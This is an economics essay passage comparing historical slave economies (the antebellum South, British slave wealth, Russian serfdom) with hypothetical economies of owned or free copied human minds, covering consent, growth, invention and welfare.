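An employer who can copy workers needs only one person willing to accept the terms. Suppose one adult in a million would agree, before being scanned, that every copy should work four years without pay. A country of 50 million adults would then supply 50 such people, each of whom could be copied to fill a million jobs, and everyone else's refusal would not raise wages. This danger is distinct from operators choosing docile minds to copy, because the person who signs need not be docile. Someone who is dying and cannot afford a scan might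 accept nearly any terms to get one. That person is in much the same position as a family selling itself in a famine, although one such family could not have supplied the labor for a whole plantation colony.

The signer also isn't quite the person who does the work. A Roman who sold himself got a share of the price. If a mother signs so that a company will pay her children, and the scan destroys her brain, her copies will remember signing and perhaps still approve. But the company pays only once, however many copies it makes, and some will still be working long after the children have spent the money. Even someone who agrees with Nozick that a person may sell himself could doubt that he may sell ten thousand others who remember being him. Ellerman's objection would apply to each copy, whatever the original wanted.

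A fixed term would protect copies less than it protected servants. An operator could delete each copy a month before its four-year term ended and start another from the original file. Freedom dues, which gave servants a reason to stay, would encourage the operator to do this. To prevent it, the contract would have to treat deletion or a reset as a breach, and a third party would have to hold the dues.

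One stolen template could supply as many workers as one signed contract, and the thief could make the theft look like consent. He can start a copy, explain the contract and ask her to sign. If she refuses, he can restart her and try different explanations until a copy agrees. Her signature would be genuine, and she would remember only the conversation that worked. English courts faced a related problem with kidnappers in the seventeenth century. They began recording servants' contracts before the ships left, which protected servants from kidnapping and honest merchants from false accusations. A similar register for copies would have to record consent before the scan, in front of someone the operator does not employ, and state how many copies the consent covers. It would also have to let each copy withdraw later, because the person giving consent has not yet done any of the work.

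## Did slavery hold back invention and industry?

One signature or one stolen file could staff an entire economy with unfree copies. Freeing workers would improve effort and job matching, but those improvements raise output only once, so Salib and Goldstein's case for freeing them depends on whether an unfree economy would keep growing. In the earlier example, free workers had to make the economy grow one percentage point faster, and even then everyone else waited 72 years to come out ahead.

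Past slave economies are the best evidence on whether forced labor slows growth, but people draw opposite conclusions from them, often because they are asking different questions. Some ask whether slave economies grew, others whether they invented new technology, and others whether their profits financed industry elsewhere. It helps to separate these questions because an economy can grow quickly for decades, or finance factories in another country, without inventing much.

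### The cotton South grew and still fell behind

The cotton South grew. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, calculate that cotton output rose 6.6 percent a year from 1800 to 1860, a roughly 46-fold increase. The real price of a prime-age enslaved man nearly tripled, so owners grew rich. But most other Americans settled elsewhere. According to Bleakley and Rhode (2025), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, states south of the Mason-Dixon line had half of the country's population in 1790, while the slave states had only 38 percent in 1860.

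Scholars known as the New Historians of Capitalism argue that slave-grown cotton was critical to the rise of the American economy. Wright (2020), in *Slavery and Anglo-American Capitalism Revisited*, replies that industry needed cheap cotton, which could have been produced without slavery. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Wright says cotton made up about 5 percent of GDP in the 1830s and exports of all kinds never exceeded 7 percent before the Civil War.

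Wright thinks the South sold less cotton than it could have, partly because it was short of workers. Congress had closed the African slave trade, and few free migrants came. Slaveholders had a reason to keep workers scarce. In 1861 Mississippi's convention voted 84 to 14 to secede and then 66 to 13 against reopening the African trade. Reopening it would have lowered the price of the people the convention's members already owned.

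Plantations also bought little from others. Cotton needed many workers at planting and at harvest, but an owner had to feed them all year, so between those seasons he had them grow corn and raise livestock. This made sense for him but left nearby farmers and manufacturers with fewer customers.

The South also built few roads, canals and railroads. In Behavioral Scientist's *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*, Wright attributes this to the kind of property slaveholders owned. An Ohio farmer's wealth was mostly in land, so a nearby canal made him richer. A planter's wealth was largely in enslaved people, whom he could move to Texas and whose price hardly depended on whether his county had a canal. Southern presidents vetoed seven bills for improving rivers and harbors between 1838 and 1860.

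Wright's best evidence comes from after the war. Railroads and merchants moved into the southeast, white farmers in the Piedmont (the hilly country east of the Appalachians) took up cotton, and by the 1880s the price in Liverpool had returned to its prewar level. This shows that the world could get cheap cotton without slavery. It is weaker evidence that slavery had held back cotton production, because railroads were spreading nearly everywhere and many freed people still grew cotton under coercive contracts.

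### Both banks of the Ohio River

When the French writers Alexis de Tocqueville and Gustave de Beaumont toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, they could not tell how much of the South's character came from slavery and how much from its climate. Comparing the two banks of the Ohio River seemed to settle the question. The soil and weather were the same on both sides, but only Kentucky allowed slavery, and Ohio looked much busier.

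In an earlier paper with the same title, Bleakley and Rhode (2024) tested this comparison statistically. They used the 1860 census for counties along the border between free and slave states, from New Jersey to Iowa and Missouri. They also compared counties up to 150 and 300 miles from the border, allowing for gradual changes from north to south and from east to west. A sudden jump at the border is then probably due to the difference in laws. The table gives their main estimates for the slave side relative to the free side.

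| Measure | Slave side compared with free side |
|---|---|
| White people per thousand acres | About 40 fewer |
| Nonwhite people per thousand acres | About 6 more |
| Farm value per acre | About 55 percent lower |
| Wages of free workers | About 10 percent higher |
| Farm productivity, within 150 miles | 2 to 5 percent lower, possibly no difference |

Land was probably not cheaper on the slave side because it was poorer, since poor land usually means low wages too, and wages were higher there. Bleakley and Rhode conclude that free people disliked living in a slave society and had to earn more to put up with it. Migrants' choices fit this explanation. Among male heads of household who had moved to the border from farther away, 69 percent of those born in the North and 59 percent of those born in the South had settled on the free side.

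The higher wages account for about half of the gap in land values. Labor's share of farm income was about 2.8 times land's share, so if crop prices don't change, a 10 percent rise in wages reduces landowners' income by about 28 percent. The free side's additional buildings and cleared land account for most of the remaining gap.

When Bleakley and Rhode moved the imaginary border 50 miles north or south, the jumps mostly disappeared. But the comparison exaggerates slavery's harm to the country as a whole. Suppose 100 families are heading west, and without slavery 50 would settle on each bank. If slavery leads 17 of the 50 bound for Kentucky to choose Ohio instead, Kentucky ends up with about half as many families as Ohio, though the country has lost none. Bleakley and Rhode accept that the two sides competed for settlers, and they wanted to study that competition.

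Joseph Francis disputes both Bleakley and Rhode's data and their conclusion. In a replication, Francis found that slavery's effect on rural population was statistically significant only from 1840, whereas they trace it back to 1790. Francis (2025) also shows that farm values in the slave states fell relative to the national average after abolition, and argues that slavery promoted growth by supplying workers to places where white Americans preferred not to settle.

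The replication is a problem for the claim that slavery held back settlement from the start. The fall in farm values is a smaller problem because it followed a destructive war. Landowners had also just lost the power to force people to work their land, so the fall partly reflects what that power had been worth to them.

### Less output and a better economy

The studies of land leave out the people who did most of the work. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, put them back with a simple formula. Let r be what an enslaved worker cost the owner each year, including the return the owner expected on the worker's price, and let c be what enslavement cost the worker. An owner kept using enslaved workers until the last one added r to the value of output. Society paid c for that output, so the gain from freeing one person is

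c − r

Hornbeck and Logan set r, the yearly output of an enslaved person, at $60, of which $30 goes to food and other upkeep and $30 to the owner. A free person on a southern farm earned about $40 a year, averaged over adults and children. If c, the cost of producing the enslaved person's output, is $100, freeing someone lowers output by $20, from $60 to $40, but lowers the cost of producing it by $60, from $100 to $40. The economy is $40 a year better off for each person freed, although it produces less.

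The hard part is finding c. Hornbeck and Logan try several methods.

| How they value the cost to the enslaved person | c | c − r | Gain for 4 million people | Share of 1860 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2.5-fold pay that freed people were offered for gang work | $100 | $40 | $160 million | 4% |
| The same, plus pay for hours outside work | $180 | $120 | $480 million | 12% |
| The value people put on their own lives | $420 | $360 | $1,440 million | 35% |

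The last row relies on studies of how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs, which typically value a life at 100 to 200 times yearly income. Hornbeck and Logan multiply $40 by 150 to get $6,000 and take 7 percent of that as a yearly cost. This assumes that enslavement is as bad as death. They point out that many formerly enslaved people described it that way, but others chose to keep living for their families or in hope of freedom, so the figure is very uncertain.

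The estimate in the first row is more reliable, though it applies the price of gang work to everyone, including children and house servants. On the other hand, most freed people refused gang work even at the higher pay, and the estimate doesn't include the harm of whippings or the sale of children. A gain of at least 4 percent therefore seems believable.

At the rate of technical progress in that period, the gains would equal 7 to 60 years of invention. But they arrive all at once, so we can learn little from them about how fast a free economy grows afterward. Hornbeck and Logan also conclude that an invention such as the cotton gin makes the economy worse off if it leads owners to force more people into work that harms them more than its output is worth.

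Allen and colleagues reach a different result for output. In their model of the 1860 economy, ending slavery raises GDP by 9.1 percent, because many freed people leave southern farms for factories and services in the North. The welfare of the enslaved rises about 1,200 percent, while that of free workers falls by 0.7 percent. No migration on that scale followed the actual emancipation, and about nine in ten Black Americans still lived in the South in 1910. The 9.1 percent is best read as how much GDP could have risen if freed people had been fully able to move and work where they chose.

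### Better seed or more torture

The South's reputation for inventing nothing came from its low patent count, which left out its main field of invention, cotton seed. US law did not allow anyone to patent a plant until 1930.

Upland cotton, the kind most southerners grew, descends from a Central American shrub that flowered too late in the year to ripen before the first American frost. Planters spent decades selecting plants that flowered earlier, gave more fiber and were easier to pick. Olmstead and Rhode consider southern breeders the best in the world at this, and note that the British failed to match them anywhere in their empire. They think better seed explains most of the fourfold rise in how much a person picked in a day.

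Part of their case rests on Sea Island cotton, a second species that planters grew along the coast of Georgia and South Carolina. Breeders did much less to make it easier to pick, and picking rates for it did not change between 1800 and 1860. If owners had simply become better at forcing people to work, picking rates should have risen for both species.

In *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”*, Baptist (2015) objects that the coast had a different labor system. People there could stop once they finished a fixed daily task, and they had long resisted any increase in it. Inland, people picked until dark under quotas that kept rising. Baptist accepts that seed explains part of the increase in picking but calls torture the ultimate cause.

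This is a fair objection to the comparison. A commenter on Baptist's post replies that picking rates for Upland cotton also rose in the older southeastern states, by 1.5 percent a year compared with 2.1 percent farther west. But Upland plantations in the southeast were mostly outside the coastal strip and may well have used quotas and whips too, so these figures cannot separate the effect of seed from that of force either.

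Another commenter raises a more serious objection to Baptist. Owners already had whips and picking books in the first decade of the century. Torture could explain sixty years of rising picking speed only if it kept becoming more effective, and Baptist gives little evidence of new methods of coercion or of pickers teaching each other faster techniques. The timing also suggests that better seed was responsible. By one estimate, based on a limited sample, daily picking jumped from 50 or 60 pounds to between 125 and 150 after a variety called Petit Gulf arrived in the late 1820s. Plausibly, better plants raised the amount a person could pick and the whip kept people close to that limit.

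In *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018), Olmstead and Rhode go further and accuse Baptist and two other historians of mishandling evidence. Baptist does seem to be wrong about prices. He says the real price of cotton fell to a quarter of its 1800 level by 1860, but on Olmstead and Rhode's figures it fell by only about a quarter.

### Why slaveholders bought fewer machines

Slaveholders had less reason than free farmers to save labor. In the earlier example based on Fleisig's model, hiring a fifth free hand added $150 to a farmer's costs, because the farmer had to raise everyone's pay to attract him. A planter could rent another enslaved worker for $110. If a machine did one hand's work for $130 a year, the farmer would buy it and the planter would not.

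This can only be part of the explanation. Slave prices were rising, which gave planters more and more reason to save labor, and a planter who needed fewer workers could sell or rent out the rest. Cotton that was easier to pick also saved labor. Every early attempt to build a picking machine failed, so the lack of one doesn't prove that nobody wanted it.

Slavery also absorbed savings. Bleakley and Rhode cite average slave prices of $377 in 1850 and $778 in 1860. At the 1860 price, the 3.95 million people enslaved that year were worth about $3.1 billion to their owners, nearly three-quarters of a year's GDP. The rise in price alone made owners about $1.3 billion richer during the decade without adding any buildings or equipment. A southern family that wanted $10,000 for its old age could hold that wealth in 13 enslaved people, while an Ohio family had to put its savings into barns, fences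 or shares in a mill.

Few southerners had the schooling that was useful in industry. Most enslaved people could not legally learn to read, and about 40 percent of southern white children attended school in 1860, compared with more than 60 percent in the North. Planters paid most of the property taxes and hired tutors for their own children, so they gained little from public schools. Near the border with the free states, schools on the slave side spent 70 percent more per pupil, but there were half as many per square mile, so children had to walk farther.

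Another reason the South was slow to build factories has more to do with cotton than with slavery. Early factories relied on women and children. Olmstead and Rhode (2020) describe an argument by the economists Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff that women's labor was worth much more relative to men's in cotton fields than in grain fields, so a southern factory had to pay more to draw women away from the fields. A cotton-growing South of free family farms might therefore have industrialized late too.

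### The blacksmith's plow

Ned, an enslaved blacksmith in Mississippi, invented a new kind of plow, and his owner, Oscar Stuart, tried to patent it. The commissioner of patents refused, and the US attorney general, Jeremiah Black, agreed with him on June 10, 1858. In *Letter from the Attorney General to Secretary of the Interior*, Black wrote that a machine invented by an enslaved person, "though it be new and useful," could not get a patent. He added that a patent issued to the master would not hold up in court against anyone who copied the machine.

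To get a patent, an applicant had to swear that he was the original inventor, which Stuart was not, and swear to his citizenship. According to *Race and Selective Legal Memory* (Swanson 2020), Ned could not swear to citizenship because the Supreme Court had decided a year earlier, in *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, that Black Americans were not citizens. The same reasoning shut out free Black inventors, who had been able to get patents before.

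Slaveholders were furious. *Invention of a Slave* (Frye, 2018) describes their argument that they owned everything their slaves produced, whether by hand or by mind. The Patent Office also turned down an application by Jefferson Davis, then a senator from Mississippi. Congress would not change the law for slaveholders, but after the southern states seceded and Davis became president of the Confederacy, Confederate patent law let owners patent their slaves' inventions.

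The ruling lasted only a few years and stopped few applications, so it cannot explain why the South had patented so little for decades. It is more useful as an example of the incentives enslaved inventors faced. Under either country's law, Ned would get only what Stuart chose to give him. An enslaved carpenter could hold back his best work until his owner offered him something for it, but once an inventor like Ned had explained his idea, his owner could use it without him.

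### Sugar profits and British cotton mills

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* that slavery and the slave trade had been vital to British industry in the eighteenth century and that industry had outgrown them by the nineteenth. Wright accepts both claims. Slave economies bought most of the cotton goods Britain exported in the eighteenth century, but after 1815 British manufacturers found customers around the world. The northern American colonies mostly did not practice slavery themselves, but they also depended on it. Between 1768 and 1772 the British West Indies were the largest market for goods from New England and the Middle Atlantic, which sent fish, grain and lumber to the sugar islands.

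Williams's claim about profits is harder to test, since rich families might have invested in both plantations and mills simply because they were rich. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, by Heblich, Redding and Voth, addresses this problem using the weather at sea. When a slave ship met bad weather, the Atlantic crossing took longer, more of the captives died, and the merchants behind the voyage lost money. Because the weather was a matter of luck, it can be used to compare otherwise similar merchants who gained different amounts from slavery.

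Heblich and colleagues used records of the compensation Parliament paid to slaveholders after 1833 to find out who held slavery wealth and where they lived in Britain. Places that gained more slavery wealth had fewer people in farming, more in manufacturing, more cotton mills and higher property values. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimate that slavery wealth raised British income by about as much as a decade of growth, and by more than 40 percent in the places most involved.

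This is good support for Williams on the local effects. But a decade of growth is a modest part of the Industrial Revolution, since by most estimates British income per person was then growing well under 1 percent a year. Spain and Portugal also took large profits from slavery without industrializing, so the money seems to have helped where people already had good uses for it. The estimate includes only income in Britain, not what the enslaved and their home countries lost, so it does not show that slavery made the world richer.

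British profits from slavery could fund mills because many slave owners lived in Britain, where mills were a good investment. In Mississippi, the best investment was usually more land and more enslaved people.

### Russia after 1861

Russia provides the best evidence on what happens to growth when forced labor ends, because the government freed the serfs of private landlords all at once in 1861, and some provinces had far more of them than others. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2018) tests whether provinces with many serfs improved more after that date than provinces with few. If both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, the extra improvement is the effect of emancipation.

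Provinces where most farm workers were serfs lagged behind before 1861 and partly caught up afterward. The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. A 2017 draft of Markevich and Zhuravskaya's study reported "very large increases" in farm productivity, peasants' living standards and industrial development, while the abstract of the published version describes "a significant but partial catch up."

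Markevich and Zhuravskaya think farm output rose because landlords could no longer raise a family's dues whenever it did well. For example, a family grows 100 sacks and gives its lord 50. If it works harder and grows 120, it keeps the extra 20 for one year. The lord then sees that it can grow more and demands 70, so the family has to keep working harder to be left with the same 50 sacks as before. A sensible family would therefore never grow the extra 20. Economists call this a ratchet. Once the dues are fixed, the family keeps the extra 20 every year.

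Emancipation left some obstacles in place. The reform gave land to village communes. Where the commune periodically redistributed land among households, families had little reason to improve fields that might go to their neighbors, and productivity grew more slowly.

In the 2017 draft, Markevich and Zhuravskaya also estimated that if Russia had freed its serfs in 1820, it would have been about 50 percent richer by 1913. Spread over the 41 years between 1820 and 1861, that is about 1 percent of extra growth a year, the same advantage that free workers had in the 72-year example. But the estimate is a projection from what happened after 1861 to an earlier Russia with few railroads or factories, and growth from catching up ends once the gap has closed.

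### Labor and capital when workers are files

Copying makes labor cheap whether or not anyone owns the copies. In the early years, a firm that pays a human accountant $80,000 would spend $30,000 a year on a program that did the same work, while a firm that owns a copy at a total cost of $15,000 would not. But a firm that hires unowned copies would not buy the program either, once copying had pushed their wage below $30,000.

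That loss of interest would do no harm if the copy were content to work for her running cost, because she would then be the cheaper way to do the accounts. Suppose instead that being owned makes her miserable, and that the harm to her is equivalent to $40,000 a year, which the firm doesn't bear. The full cost of her work is then $55,000, and the firm should have bought the program. Planters who relied on slavery instead of buying machines likewise left the suffering of enslaved people out of their costs.

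Hardware would stay scarce even if labor did not. An operator running a million copies at $10 a year each would save $100,000 a year by cutting that cost 1 percent. Free copies who paid for their own hardware would want the same saving, so inventors would have good reason under either system to work on chips, power and the software that runs minds.

Owners could not store their wealth in copies as southern families stored it in people, because nobody pays $778 for a file that anyone holding it can duplicate for a few cents. They would have to put their savings elsewhere, probably into hardware, which adds to what an economy can produce. Exclusive rights to templates could bring back the old pattern, since an investor who pays $10 million for the sole right to copy a particular chemist has built nothing new. Like the Mississippi convention, owners of such rights would be voting to protect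 the value of their property if they voted against scanning anyone better.

Free copies might avoid countries that allowed ownership, as white settlers avoided Kentucky. Slave owners there made up for roughly 40 missing settlers with only about 6 enslaved people, because each additional worker was expensive. An operator could replace 40 missing free copies with owned ones within minutes, so its data centers would not sit half empty. Comparing land or hardware prices across the border might then show no sign of a problem.

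GDP could be just as misleading. Suppose ten billion owned copies live near subsistence. Each costs $10 a year to run, brings its owner 10 cents a year above that, and would need $5 a year to accept being owned. By Hornbeck and Logan's formula, freeing a copy is worth its running cost plus that $5, minus the $10.10 it produces. That comes to $4.90 a year per copy, or $49 billion a year in total. If the copies did the same work when free, output would not change.

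### When the workers are also the inventors

In the cotton South, the people who bred the seed were mostly not the people who picked the crop, at least as far as the records credit anyone with the breeding. Planters could therefore beat the pickers without discouraging the breeders. This means that findings about cotton mainly show how force affects the amount of work people do with methods that others invented. An economy of copied engineers and chemists would depend on the same minds to invent the methods and to do the work.

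Force could then affect the growth rate as well as the level of output. Hornbeck and Logan's figures imply that enslaved people produced up to 50 percent more than they would have if free. If an economy of unfree copies had that full 50 percent advantage but grew 1 percentage point a year more slowly because its chemists held back ideas, a free economy would overtake it after about 41 years, and the gap would keep widening.

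Copied researchers would have good reason to hold back. A chemist who solves one problem this month will probably be given two next month, just as a Russian family that grew more grain owed more. For routine work, an operator could test duplicates to learn what a copy can do, so holding back would gain the copy nothing. For discoveries, the operator would learn very little from duplicates. Freedom alone might not solve this either. If a family of free copies shared all its earnings equally, much like a Russian commune, each member would gain almost nothing from an invention.

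The law might also put a copied inventor in Ned's position. In 2022 a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a human being can be the inventor on a patent. If courts classed copies as software, a copy could not get a patent, and her operator could not truthfully swear to having made the invention. The operator would probably keep the invention secret. Other people might then wait longer to use it than they would under a patent, which publishes the idea and eventually expires.

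Copying could make force more productive by spreading any improvement it extracts from one worker to the rest. Baptist's critics doubt that pickers under the whip kept discovering faster methods and passing them on. Charles Ball, who wrote about his own enslavement, reported that a man who first saw a cotton field at 25 would never become a first-rate picker. But if one copy in a thousand found a faster method, the operator could save that copy and start all later ones from it.

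An operator could use both owned and free workers. For example, it could own a million bookkeepers and use some of their earnings to pay free physicists, just as some British slave fortunes paid for mills that hired workers for wages. The economy would lose the small improvements that free bookkeepers would make to their own jobs, but growth might otherwise slow very little. Salib and Goldstein's argument from growth would then be a good reason to free the physicists but a weak one to free the bookkeepers.

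The free physicists might not want to work there, since an operator who owns minds might decide to claim ownership of theirs too. If they asked for 10 percent extra, as free workers did on the slave side of the Ohio, an operator making a profit of $45,000 a year on each owned accountant could easily pay it.
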